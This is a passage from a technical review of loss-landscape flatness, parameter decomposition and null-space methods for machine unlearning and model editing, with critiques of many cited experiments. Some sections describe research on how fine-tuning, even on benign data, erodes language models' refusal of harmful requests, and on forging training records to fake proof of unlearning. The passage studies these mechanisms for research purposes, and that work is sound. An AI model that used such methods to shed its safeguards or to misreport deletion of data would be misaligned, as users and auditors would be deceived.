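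If the loss is w², it stays below ε for w between −√ε and √ε, a range with width proportional to ε^½. Each direction with ordinary curvature therefore adds ½ to λ, while a completely flat direction adds nothing. In such simple cases, 2λ is the number of directions that are not flat. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares two solutions, one with λ = 7 and the other with three more fixed parameters and λ = 8.5.

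The coefficient λ can also describe surfaces where the Hessian's rank is misleading. Lau and colleagues compare w₁² + w₂², where λ = 1, with w₁²w₂⁴, where λ = ¼. The second surface has a Hessian of zero at the origin, so counting free dimensions by rank would give two. The loss is zero along each axis, but it equals t⁶ along the diagonal w₁ = w₂ = t, so two flat directions do not always span a flat plane.

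Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead take many small, noisy training steps while pulling the parameters back towards the trained setting w*. From the average loss L̄ at the points visited, they estimate

λ̂ = (n / log n) · (L̄ − L(w*)),

where n is the number of training examples. The more freely the parameters can move without raising the loss, the smaller the estimate.

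Mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficient for networks with only linear layers, and the estimates matched it in such networks of up to 100 million parameters. No exact value is available for the image classifier ResNet-18, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates only between similar models. The coefficient seems to be related to redundancy in practice, since *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) finds that models with larger coefficients tend to be harder to compress.

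By definition, the coefficient describes only the limit of very small changes in loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) explains it in terms of infinitesimal parameter changes that leave the loss the same. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring it at a chosen amount of extra loss, ε, instead. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. With c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1. The measured coefficient is ½ much closer to zero, where the quadratic term dominates, and ¼ much further out, where the quartic term dominates. The number of redundant parameters therefore depends on how much extra loss one accepts.

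### Directions that only some inputs use

All of these counts average over a dataset, so none of them shows which inputs need a particular direction. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find those inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's parameters into vectors, called components, that add up to the original parameters, with the aim that any one input needs as few components as possible. A component can spread across many weights and layers.

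For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in one component. Changing the parameters along this component would alter the output on inputs that require the fact, but on other inputs, deleting the component would have no effect. Braun and colleagues describe such components as degenerate directions over a subset of the data. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) makes the same assumption and searches for directions that strongly affect some outputs without affecting others.

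Researchers then need a test for whether a component is idle on a given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) measures a component's importance by how far one can shrink it without changing the output. The researchers train a small network to predict this importance, then check the predictions by shrinking the components it predicts are unimportant by random amounts.

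Shrinking components in many combinations matters because two of them can cancel each other. If one adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one shifts the output by 5. Shrinking both at the same rate also leaves the output constant, so a loss plot along their sum would be flat even though each component has a large effect.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the test stricter by also searching for the combinations that do the most damage. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found 9,972 components in use. On average, the model needed only 205 of them (2.1%) at each position in a text, although each component was important for some inputs.

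The separation is not exact. Shrinking the supposedly idle components by random amounts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, and deleting them raised it to 2.94. A search for harmful combinations did far more damage, with the divergence between the altered and original models' predictions reaching 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search is not necessarily desirable, but these results limit how safely one can treat the components as unused.

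For unlearning, the most useful component would be one that is necessary for the forget examples but not for any retained example. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues hand-edited the components involved in predicting emotions and predictably changed the model's behaviour. Finding a component used only for particular forget examples would be harder, since it would require checking the component's importance on each retained example, including the rare ones that an average loss hides.

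## How far a flat region extends and how to measure it

Removing the slope from an unlearning step leaves its curvature in place, so the retained loss can still rise. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, work out the remaining change for PRISM, an unlearning method for language models. PRISM takes each forgetting gradient and subtracts the part that lies along the gradient of the retained loss R. If g is the rest and η the learning rate, then

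R(θ − ηg) − R(θ) = ½η² gᵀHg + smaller terms,

where H is the Hessian of the retained loss. The term proportional to η vanishes because g is perpendicular to the retained gradient. Yan and colleagues accordingly claim only "first-order safety". This is still worth having. In their test on the Harry Potter books, the score for retained knowledge was 49.6 with the subtraction and 32.6 without it.

Over many steps, the rise in retained loss depends on whether the method recomputes the retained gradient at each step. Suppose the retained loss is (x² + y²)/2 and the network is at (1, 0), where the gradient points along x. Moving a distance of 1 straight along y raises the loss from 0.5 to 1. But if the method takes 100 steps of length 0.01, each perpendicular to the current gradient, the path stays close to the circular contour and the loss rises by only 0.005. PRISM recomputes the gradient at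 each step, but from a small sample of retained data, so the loss on other retained examples may still have a slope along the step.

### Why flatness near the centre can end

Measurements at the centre of a plot may not show where a flat region ends. Suppose a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is −1 on every retained example, so the neuron outputs zero, which is also the correct output. Raising its bias by t doesn't change the output until t exceeds 1. Beyond that the neuron outputs t − 1, so at t = 3 the squared error is 4. The slope, the curvature and all higher derivatives are zero at the centre, so only evaluating the loss further out would reveal the rise.

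In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured a more gradual version of this in a language model with 127 million parameters. They added random noise with standard deviation α to every weight. The loss started at 3.05 and rose by 0.08 at α = 0.01, 0.63 at α = 0.02 and 3.03 at α = 0.03. If curvature at the centre were the only cause, the last two rises would have been 0.32 and 0.72.

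Moving along two flat directions at once can also raise the loss, as with the loss w₁²w₂⁴ described earlier. In a network, this can happen when one change creates a signal and another makes a later layer respond to it. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, both weights are zero, and the correct output is zero. Changing either weight alone has no effect, but changing both by t produces an output of t² on the input 1, so the squared error is t⁴, or 16 at t = 2.

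Two parameter changes that each leave the loss unchanged can still raise it when combined, and the curvature at a minimum cannot reveal this. The Hessian there has no negative eigenvalues, so if two directions have zero curvature, the mixed term between them is zero and their sum has zero curvature too. Any increase in loss from combining them must come from higher-order terms. Away from a minimum, the mixed term can also contribute. For example, the loss xy is constant along both axes but equals t² at the point (t, t).

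Changes that lie exactly in the null space of each layer's retained inputs can be combined without changing the loss on those inputs, because the proof of exact invariance covers all layers at once. Combining directions that are flat for different reasons can change the loss. For example, one change may produce a result that no later layer uses, while another is harmless only when that result is absent. A contour plot with both directions as axes would show the problem, but two separate line plots would not. Covering every pair of 100 flat directions would take 4,950 contour plots, and some harmful combinations may involve three or more directions.

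### Random and worst-case slices in language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues also took slices through three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored each changed model on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests. Along random directions, the scores stayed level for some distance and then collapsed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal score stayed at 1 up to α = 0.001, and the mathematics score at 0.84 up to α = 0.0015. The programming score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at α = 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

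These moves are long because the noise affects billions of weights. By their calculation, α = 0.003 corresponds to a distance of about 251. The plateau was nearly twice as wide in a model with 32 billion parameters and barely present in one with half a billion.

They then used an optimiser to search for the most damaging direction of the same length. In every model, all the scores collapsed along the resulting directions at the smallest step plotted. The plateau therefore describes typical random directions and does not give a safe distance for an update chosen another way.

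In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the shape of the slice along a fine-tuning direction depended on the training data. The slice towards an official fine-tuned version of the model resembled a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, gave a narrower and sharper slice. The refusal score collapsed quickly along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, while the other scores stayed level. An unlearning update could likewise leave most performance measures unchanged but destroy one that nobody plotted.

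The plateau appears mainly because each answer is scored as either right or wrong. If the model's probability for the correct next word falls from 0.9 to 0.6, that word is still the most likely one, so the answer may not change. But the loss on that word rises from about 0.11 to 0.51. When Chen, Wei and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood instead, the slice was smooth and had no plateau. They argue that right-or-wrong scoring doesn't fully explain the plateau, because models on it often worded their answers differently and still reached the correct result. This is evidence that the models' abilities are robust, but it also means that their behaviour was already changing.

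Loss is therefore a more sensitive measure than accuracy of whether an update leaves a network unchanged, and a flat accuracy plot is weaker evidence than a flat loss plot. Their plots also rescale every score to run from 0 to 1. A fall in the programming score from 0.88 to 0.86 then takes up only about 2% of the height, so readers need the raw values as well.

### What a sample of random directions can prove

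Chen, Wei and colleagues found with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusal score unchanged when the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.01.

The arithmetic is simplest when every sampled direction turns out flat. If a share p of all directions is flat, the chance that n independent random ones are all flat is pⁿ. The 99% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is 1%:

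p = 0.01^(1/n).

Ten flat directions give a lower bound of 63%, 43 give 89.8% and 44 give 90.1%. So 44 flat directions are enough to support the claim that at least 90% of directions are flat, whatever the number of parameters. Chen, Wei and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.01 with 0.005 and raises the number needed to 51.

The paper reports sampling 100,000 directions. If all of them had been flat, the bound would have exceeded 99.99%, so a bound close to 90% would mean that nearly a tenth were not. The noise level is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, which describe the same model's refusal score as constant only up to 0.001 and elsewhere give 0.003 as the size of its flat region. The claim that most directions are flat seems sound, but how far they stay flat is uncertain.

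Even a perfect sample would not rule out a rare harmful direction. After 44 flat results, up to 10% of directions could still be harmful, and after 100,000, about one in 20,000 could be. The worst direction and its close neighbours may make up a far smaller share than that. In a network with a million parameters, the chance that a random direction has a cosine above 0.01 with any given direction is below 10⁻²¹. Random sampling would almost never find the worst direction, but an optimiser can follow the gradient towards it.

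*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains why random directions look so safe. In a network with n parameters, a random direction is equally likely to point any way, so on average 1/n of its squared length lies along each of n perpendicular axes. If the behaviour of interest depends on a subspace of d directions, then on average d/n of the squared length lies in that subspace.

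In a network with ten million parameters and 100 equally sensitive directions, a random step has on average a hundred-thousandth of its squared length in the sensitive subspace. It must therefore be about 316 times as long as a step inside that subspace to raise the loss by the same amount.

The random control suggested earlier may therefore look as flat as the supposed null-space direction, even if the computed null space is wrong. A stricter control would be the unlearning update before projection, rescaled to the same length.

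Chen, Wei and colleagues do derive a guarantee that covers every direction, but it applies to the average score of a model with fresh noise added to its weights. If that average is p, then after any weight change Δ it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.61 after a change of length 0.003 and only 0.02 after a change of length 0.01. One run of fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights by 3.14, far beyond the range in which the guarantee is useful.

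Flatness along random directions may still help during fine-tuning, though less than the slices suggest. Chen, Wei and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter model with noise added to its weights. At α = 0.03 along a random direction, its loss rose by 0.25, about a twelfth of the 3.03 rise in the ordinary model. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, loss on the original kind of text rose by 0.40 with noise training, only about a quarter less than the 0.55 rise without it.

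### Straight slices and training paths

Training computes a new direction at every step, so its path can start along a flat direction and then turn away from it, which a slice in a fixed direction doesn't show. Suppose the retained loss is 50y², so x is a harmless direction and y is not, and someone trains the network to minimise −x − xy. At (0, 0), this objective slopes only along x, and a slice in that direction shows a retained loss of zero at any distance. Once x is positive, the objective also falls as y increases. With very small steps, x is about t and y is about t²/2 after training time t, so the retained loss is about 12.5t⁴ and grows by a factor of about 16 when the training time doubles.

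Springer and colleagues argue that this effect explains why fine-tuning on innocent data can make a language model stop refusing harmful requests. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the model's predictions diverge from the original ones as the weights move. Their argument needs three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions account for nearly all the curvature of the behaviour to be preserved.
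- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along these sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the fine-tuning gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least γ, weighted by how sensitive they are.

If g is the fine-tuning gradient at the start and G the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, the path begins as

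θ(t) − θ* ≈ −tg + ½t²Gg.

Initial orthogonality makes the first term small within the sensitive subspace, so the second term dominates. The weighted drift into that subspace is at least about ½γt². The damage is half the square of this drift, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8. In the example with x and y, γ is 10, which again gives 12.5t⁴.

The drift result follows from the conditions, but the proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. It subtracts an error that may be proportional to t³, which would outweigh the t⁴ term when t is small. Any slight overlap at the start also adds a drift proportional to t, which is the largest term at first. The worked example has neither complication. In a real network, the fourth-power law could at best describe an intermediate stage of training.

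Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets. Another model rated their answers to 520 harmful requests on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B raised its rating from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77 on three benign datasets, and to between 3.65 and 4.51 on the other four. For each run, the researchers computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the weight change Δ and the Fisher matrix F, using random projections to keep the matrices small.

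In full fine-tuning, the overlap score was generally higher for the datasets that did the most damage. The main exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for their harmful effect. This set raised Llama's rating to 3.70, but its overlap score was not clearly different from those of the benign sets.

With low-rank adaptation, the score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that this kind of training introduces new dominant directions, which makes the original model's Fisher matrix a poor guide. It may also increase the importance of second-order effects, which the score does not measure. The results do not support their claim that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, because two of the benign datasets left Llama's rating at 1.10, slightly below where it started.

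The experiments do not test the fourth-power law, because they neither estimate γ nor track the damage over time. The overlap score uses only the final weight change, so it cannot distinguish drift caused by curvature from overlap that was present at the first step. The evidence for low-rank sensitivity is also weaker than it looks, because a Fisher matrix computed from 100 examples has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, which made some concentration certain.

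In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how curvature changes during training. Training a model to refuse harmful requests reduced the largest Fisher eigenvalues for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the largest eigenvalue for refusals in one weight matrix of the final layer grew 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. In the worst reported case, such fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests from almost zero to 85.7%.

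The surface of the refusal loss had not changed, but the model had moved to a steeper part of it, which a plot centred on the original model might not reach. It is less clear whether the sharper curvature caused the failure. Guo and colleagues estimate curvature from squared gradients on the desired refusals, and these gradients tend to grow when a model no longer predicts refusals well, so the sharper curvature could be partly a result of the failure. They also found that low-rank adaptation limited the early damage but protected less as the fine-tuning data increased.

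### When a fixed null space remains valid

If every training step lies exactly in a fixed null space, the sum of the steps does too, so the path stays in that space even if it curves. In the example with x and y, projecting every step onto x keeps y at zero, however strongly the training objective couples the two. By the exact invariance proved earlier, a network updated this way gives the same outputs on the covered inputs throughout training. Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates into a null space protects a model only at the start of training, but their theorem does not establish this because it assumes ordinary gradient descent without projection.

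Research on knowledge editing shows that the condition is hard to meet over a long path. Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a language model, often through thousands of successive edits. AlphaEdit, one such method, computes a null space from a sample of the model's existing knowledge and confines each edit to that space. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) confirms that an exact null space would preserve the sampled knowledge through any number of edits. But here too an exact null space rarely exists, so AlphaEdit treats singular values below 0.02 as zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that sampling also makes the projector approximate.

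Liu and colleagues measured the resulting leakage as the size of ΔK, where Δ is the total weight change so far and the columns of K are the protected inputs. Across 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an older method without a projection. Such errors accumulate faster when they point in similar directions. The sum of 2,000 errors of equal size is 2,000 times as large as one error if they all point the same way, but only about 45 times as large if they are mutually perpendicular.

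The same measurement would suit unlearning. Researchers could compute ΔK at each layer throughout training to follow the actual path rather than a straight slice. ΔK would not measure how much a given leak affects the loss, so they would still need to evaluate the retained loss at the same points.

Test results differ on how soon the leakage becomes serious. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) found that edits remained highly effective in all four models up to 2,000 edits. Results then varied by model. The models shared a decline around 5,000 edits, and some recovered partially or almost fully by 10,000, but none collapsed catastrophically. Liu and colleagues report that existing editors typically fail by 10,000 edits. Their method penalizes leakage and recomputes the null space periodically, for example after every 1,000 edits.

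A fixed null space also becomes outdated as edits accumulate. Later edits should preserve each new fact, but a projector computed at the start does not cover it. *EvoEdit* (2025) measured how much of the inputs for earlier edits remained in the space open to further changes. The amount was several orders of magnitude larger in AlphaEdit than in a method that updates its projector after each edit.

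In unlearning, deleting more examples shrinks the retained set, so an exact null space computed earlier is still valid, though it restricts updates more than necessary. Adding retained examples can make it invalid. Changing biases or other unprojected parameters can also make it invalid, because later layers then receive different inputs from the ones used to compute the null space.

Small updates can make even a weak projection look effective. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's default projector removes only a few dozen directions and is nearly the identity matrix, so it barely changes an update. Switching it off made little difference in most of the settings they tried. A separate penalty on the size of each update mattered far more. Making the projection stricter protected unrelated facts better but made the edits much less successful.

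UNSC's projection seems to do more than AlphaEdit's, judging by the random-subspace test described earlier.

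## What level loss on retained data leaves open about forgetting

The original network, which has forgotten nothing, sits at the centre of the contour plot. If the retained loss is level from there to the unlearned network, both lie on the same contour. The plot can therefore show that a change does not raise the loss on retained data, but not that it made the network forget anything.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, explain why this also undermines a natural definition of unlearning, which is to minimise the loss on the retained data. They first consider models with too few parameters to fit all their data, where the retained loss has a single minimum that unlearning should reach. But a model with enough parameters can fit all its training examples exactly, in many different ways. The original model then already minimises the retained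 loss, and so does a model retrained without the forget data.

They also prove that when a model fits its training data exactly, the retained and forget losses both have zero gradient, so a method that steps along those gradients leaves the parameters unchanged, apart from any random noise it adds. The proof covers losses that are lowest when the prediction equals the correct answer. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the network assigns more probability to the correct answer, so in practice its gradients become small but not zero. UNSC avoids the problem by training towards a substitute label, which the original model does not fit.

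Block and colleagues' remedy is to pick the simplest of all the models that minimise the retained loss:

θᵣ = argmin R(θ), subject to θ minimising the retained loss.

R measures complexity, for example by the length of the parameter vector or the number of active neurons. Solving this directly would amount to retraining, so they start from the trained parameters θ* and look for a change Δ that makes R(θ* + Δ) small while satisfying

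∇f(θ*, xᵢ)·Δ = 0 for every retained input xᵢ,

where f is the model's output. To first order, such a change leaves the retained outputs alone. Every change in an exact null space of the retained data satisfies this condition, but the reverse is not true. For a linear model the condition is exact, and they prove that the method then finds the shortest weight vector that fits the retained data. For other networks they add a penalty that limits Δ.

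Their practical algorithm, MinNorm-OG, alternates between shrinking the parameters under this condition and ordinary training on retained data. To test it, they trained a small network on retained points from a sine curve and on forget points that all had the value 1.5. After unlearning, they measured the largest gap between the network's output and the sine curve for inputs from −15 to 15. The table gives medians over 20 trials, by number of passes through the data.

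| Method | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on retained data | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Raising the forget loss | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

Block and colleagues observe that methods which mainly reduce the retained loss have difficulty moving away from the original solution, as expected if that solution already fits the retained points. MinNorm-OG does better, though its gap of 0.84 is still large for a curve that ranges only from −1 to 1.

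The definition also depends on the complexity measure R, since the simplest model under one measure may not be the simplest under another. The simplest model that fits the retained data is a reasonable target for unlearning, but it may differ from the model that retraining would produce, because ordinary training need not find the simplest model under either measure.

### When both losses match but the model is wrong

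Adding a contour plot of the forget loss lets us rule out the original model, but it may not let us identify the retrained one. In the three-weight model, the trained weights are (1, 2, 1). Changing the third weight by α keeps the retained loss at zero and raises the forget loss to 4α². Changes of −1 and +1 therefore both give a retained loss of 0 and a forget loss of 4.

Only the move of −1 reaches (1, 2, 0), the weights that training from zero on the retained examples alone would produce. This is also the shortest weight vector that fits those examples, so it is the model that Block and colleagues' definition selects. The move of +1 reaches (1, 2, 2). On the forget input, the original model outputs 5, the retrained model outputs 3, and the model after the +1 move outputs 7. The +1 move therefore takes the model further from the retrained one, but neither contour plot shows this.

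A higher forget loss is not a better sign either. A move of −2 gives a forget loss of 16 and an output of 1, which overshoots the retrained model's output. Researchers could detect both errors in an experiment by comparing outputs with those of a retrained model, but a company that uses unlearning to avoid the cost of retraining has no such model.

The retrained model also depends on where training starts. The third input is zero in both retained examples, so training on them never changes the third weight. If that weight starts at 5, retraining ends at (1, 2, 5), which outputs 13 on the forget input. Weight decay would largely remove this dependence by shrinking the third weight towards zero. Without it, retraining from different random starting weights gives different models, all with zero retained loss.

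### Different models on one smooth path

Large networks can also match on several scores and differ on another. Cheng and Amiri studied this through mode connectivity, the finding that a path of low loss often joins two separately trained networks. For two unlearned models, they also require that the retained loss at each point on the path be no higher, and the forget loss no lower, than a straight-line interpolation between the losses at the two ends. They tested 16 points on each path, using both straight paths and curved ones with a trained midpoint.

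One path joined two language models that had used a method called RMU to unlearn a collection of BBC news articles. The scores for reciting the articles, knowing their content and knowing related retained material barely changed along the path, but a measure of privacy leakage, whose ideal value is zero, ranged from −100 to +100. In a plot of only the retained and forget scores, all these models would have looked interchangeable.

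In another experiment, where the models classified drug interactions described in biomedical texts, accuracy on the forget data stayed level along the path while accuracy on the retained and test data varied a lot. A level score on either the forget data or the retained data is therefore poor evidence about the other.

Models on a smooth path may still have unlearned poorly. Cheng and Amiri measured the barrier on each path, which is how far a forget score rises above the worse of the two ends. The largest barrier was 18.1 for a one-billion-parameter model that had to forget 1% of its data, and zero for an eight-billion-parameter model that had to forget 10%. But they note that the smoother paths came with worse unlearning, so a smooth path may connect two models that both failed to unlearn well.

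The training procedure also affected where the models ended up. The largest barrier between two runs averaged 3.0 when they differed only in their random choices, and 8.8 when one of them also presented its examples in a planned order. Cheng and Amiri infer that runs that differ in this second way often end in separate basins, even with the same unlearning objective.

Forgetting sets in unevenly along the straight line from the original model to the unlearned one, and different kinds appear at different points. The models first stopped reproducing the forget text word for word, and their ability to answer questions about it declined later. A test that only checks whether a model recites the text could therefore count a model partway along the line as having forgotten it, even though the model can still answer questions about it.

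Some unevenness in forgetting is unsurprising. In the three-weight model, the forget loss has zero slope at the start, so halfway from the original to the retrained model it has reached only 1, a quarter of its final value of 4. The zero slope doesn't explain the order in which recitation and knowledge disappear, so that order is more informative.

Cheng and Amiri interpolated linearly between the parameters of unlearned and retrained models on TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious authors. For most methods, general performance stayed fairly stable along the line, but the forgetting scores did not. Only negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to treat the forget answers as undesirable, gave a smooth path to the retrained model. They conclude that most methods use different internal mechanisms from retraining to forget. This is plausible but goes slightly beyond the evidence,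 because networks that behave alike can also have a barrier between them.

### Guessing what was in the training data

Networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones. A membership inference attack uses such differences to predict whether a particular example was in the training data. If the attack still classifies the forget examples as training data after unlearning, the network probably still contains some information about them.

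Chen and colleagues ran an attack that uses the network's confidence to classify examples as training data or not, and reported the share of forget examples classified as not training data. A retrained model scored 1.0. UNSC scored about 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

These scores provide information that the accuracies don't. On CIFAR-10, Fisher forgetting and UNSC had almost the same retained accuracy, and both cut accuracy on the deleted class to below 1%. But Fisher forgetting scored below 0.8 in the attack, so the attack still recognised more than a fifth of the deleted images as training data.

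A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. An attack that labelled every example "not in the training data" would give any model a score of 1.0, including the original. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the attack correctly identifies examples that the model did train on, which we would need to know to rule this out. A better attack might also find traces that a simple one misses.

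The attack can also pass models whose weights have moved to the wrong place. Suppose it classifies an example as training data if the example's loss is below 1. In the three-weight model, the forget example has a loss of 0 at the original weights, so the attack classifies it as training data. After moves of −1, +1 and −2, the loss is 4, 4 and 16, so all three models pass.

When the forget data are a random sample, rather than the whole classes that Chen and colleagues deleted, a retrained network still does well on them, so the attack would wrongly identify some of them as training data. The unlearned model should then match the retrained model's score, even if that score is well below a perfect 1.0.

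### What remains inside the network

A classifier can stop predicting a class without losing anything it has learned about that class. Its last layer computes a score for each class, which includes a constant called a bias. Lowering the forgotten class's bias never raises the loss on retained examples, because that class is a wrong answer for all of them, but it raises the loss on the forgotten class without limit. Contour plots of both losses would look ideal, even though every activation before the last layer is unchanged.

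Researchers have to examine the activations to detect this. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) examined them for SalUn, the method that caused severe over-unlearning in Chen and colleagues' comparison. SalUn trains the network on forget images with random wrong labels and changes only the weights for which the forget loss has the largest gradients. They deleted one class at a time from ResNet-18 classifiers, for ten classes in each dataset.

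Two tests used the network's features, the activations just before the final classification. Prototype recovery averaged the features of five images from the deleted class and checked whether other images of that class lay closest to this average. The linear probe test trained a simple new classifier on the features and measured how many images of the deleted class it recognised.

SalUn reduced accuracy on the deleted class to 0%, but the class was still easy to recover on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentages. The second row comes from a variant that updated only the layers before the last block and the final classifier.

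| Model | CIFAR-10 recovery | CIFAR-10 probe | CIFAR-100 recovery | CIFAR-100 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 93.2 | 98.0 | 25.5 | 92.5 |
| Earlier layers only | 92.1 | 96.8 | 59.0 | 92.2 |
| Retrained | 41.5 | 91.8 | 25.5 | 87.4 |

Before unlearning, prototype recovery on CIFAR-10 was 94.3%, so SalUn hardly changed it. A probe on a retrained network, which has never seen the deleted class, still recognises 91.8% of that class's images, because features learned from other classes also help to distinguish it. A high probe score alone therefore doesn't prove memory of the class. The evidence is the difference between the scores of the unlearned and retrained networks, which is about six percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100.

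On CIFAR-100, SalUn matches retraining on the prototype recovery test but not on the probe test. Habbati and colleagues attribute this to updates in the last layers, which move the class's images around in feature space but leave the class separable from the others. This movement can defeat a test based on distance to an average. An auditor who used only prototype recovery would have concluded that SalUn worked as well as retraining.

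The choice of which weights to update made little difference to these results. On CIFAR-10, Habbati and colleagues measured recovery of 93.9% when they replaced SalUn's selection with a random one of the same size, and 93.6% when they updated all the weights. Before unlearning, about 92% of the forget gradient's squared length was in the later part of the network, so all three versions changed much the same layers. Updating only the earlier layers also cut accuracy on the deleted class to between 0% and 4%, so many different weight changes can suppress a class, although none in these experiments erased it.

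Habbati and colleagues did not test UNSC, and the evidence about it is mixed. UNSC also trains on output labels, and they suspect that this kind of objective leaves a class's internal structure intact. But UNSC's substitute labels are not random and might move the forgotten images in among those of similar classes. In a two-dimensional map of the features published by Chen and colleagues, the deleted class spreads out and overlaps with its neighbours. That is encouraging, but classes that overlap in two dimensions can still be separate in more, so a linear probe would be a stronger test.

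Traces of the forget data can also survive the method that Block and colleagues propose. For networks with one hidden layer, they measure complexity by the number of active neurons. They first change only the output weights to make some neurons unnecessary, then set those neurons' incoming weights to zero. They conclude that the resulting network shows no trace of the forget data, even in its internal representation. However, the remaining neurons keep the incoming weights they learned from the full dataset, so they could still respond to features that mattered only for the forget data.

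### Whether final weights can show forgetting at all

All the tests so far examine a finished model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that this cannot show whether the forget data was used in training, because the same weights can arise with or without it. They compare training to building a castle from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends own identical bricks, nobody can tell from the finished castle whose brick was used.

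In the three-weight model, training on all three examples ends at (1, 2, 1) from any starting point. Training on only the two retained examples also ends there if the third weight starts at 1. Someone who sees only the final weights therefore cannot know whether the forget example was used in training.

Thudi and colleagues' argument is more general and does not rely on changing the starting point. Training usually proceeds in steps, each of which uses the average gradient of a batch of examples. If the updates from single examples have total variance σ², the average over a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b. The chance that a batch's update lies more than ε from the mean is then at most

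σ²/(bε²).

Two large batches from the same source therefore tend to produce nearly the same step, even if they share no examples. An owner could edit the training record, replacing each batch that contained the forget example with one that did not, and present the result as proof of retraining without changing the weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

They tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a particular image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the remaining error in the weights was around 0.000001. The error stayed below 0.0001 even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset.

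These errors are less impressive than they seem, because a single image also contributes very little to a step. The learning rate was 0.01, so an image with a gradient of length 1 contributes only 0.00001 to a step with 1,000 images. The forged step can therefore differ from the real one by a noticeable fraction of the deleted image's contribution, and by a larger fraction if that image's gradient was small.

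Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm. An outside auditor has to verify a model owner's claim to have run a suitable procedure. They acknowledge that stricter checks might catch their forgeries and that their theorem proves only that forgeable datasets exist.

Later papers dispute how serious the threat is. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that existing forgeries leave errors well above normal hardware noise, so a verifier can detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that a randomly drawn data point will almost never work as a replacement unless someone engineers the data for that purpose. Both papers make a training record more trustworthy, but the verifier still needs that record because these results don't provide a way to detect forgetting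 from the weights alone.

Another response is to test a model's behaviour without comparing it with a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also treats definitions based on retraining as generally not auditable. It proposes a criterion of statistical independence that one can check on the model's outputs, and proves that this criterion, together with a limit on lost performance, implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense.

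A position between the two is to judge the unlearning procedure by many of the models it produces. Suppose the third weight in the three-weight model starts at a random value. Retraining on the retained examples doesn't change that weight, so different runs end with different values. An unlearning procedure that does nothing always returns a third weight of 1. Retraining could produce that result once, but not a hundred times in a row.

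Certified unlearning turns this comparison into a guarantee. In its simplest form, it requires that for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S],

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0, the two procedures produce each model with the same probability. If ε is 0.1, no probability differs by more than about 11%. The procedure that does nothing fails for every finite ε, because it always returns a model that retraining almost never produces.

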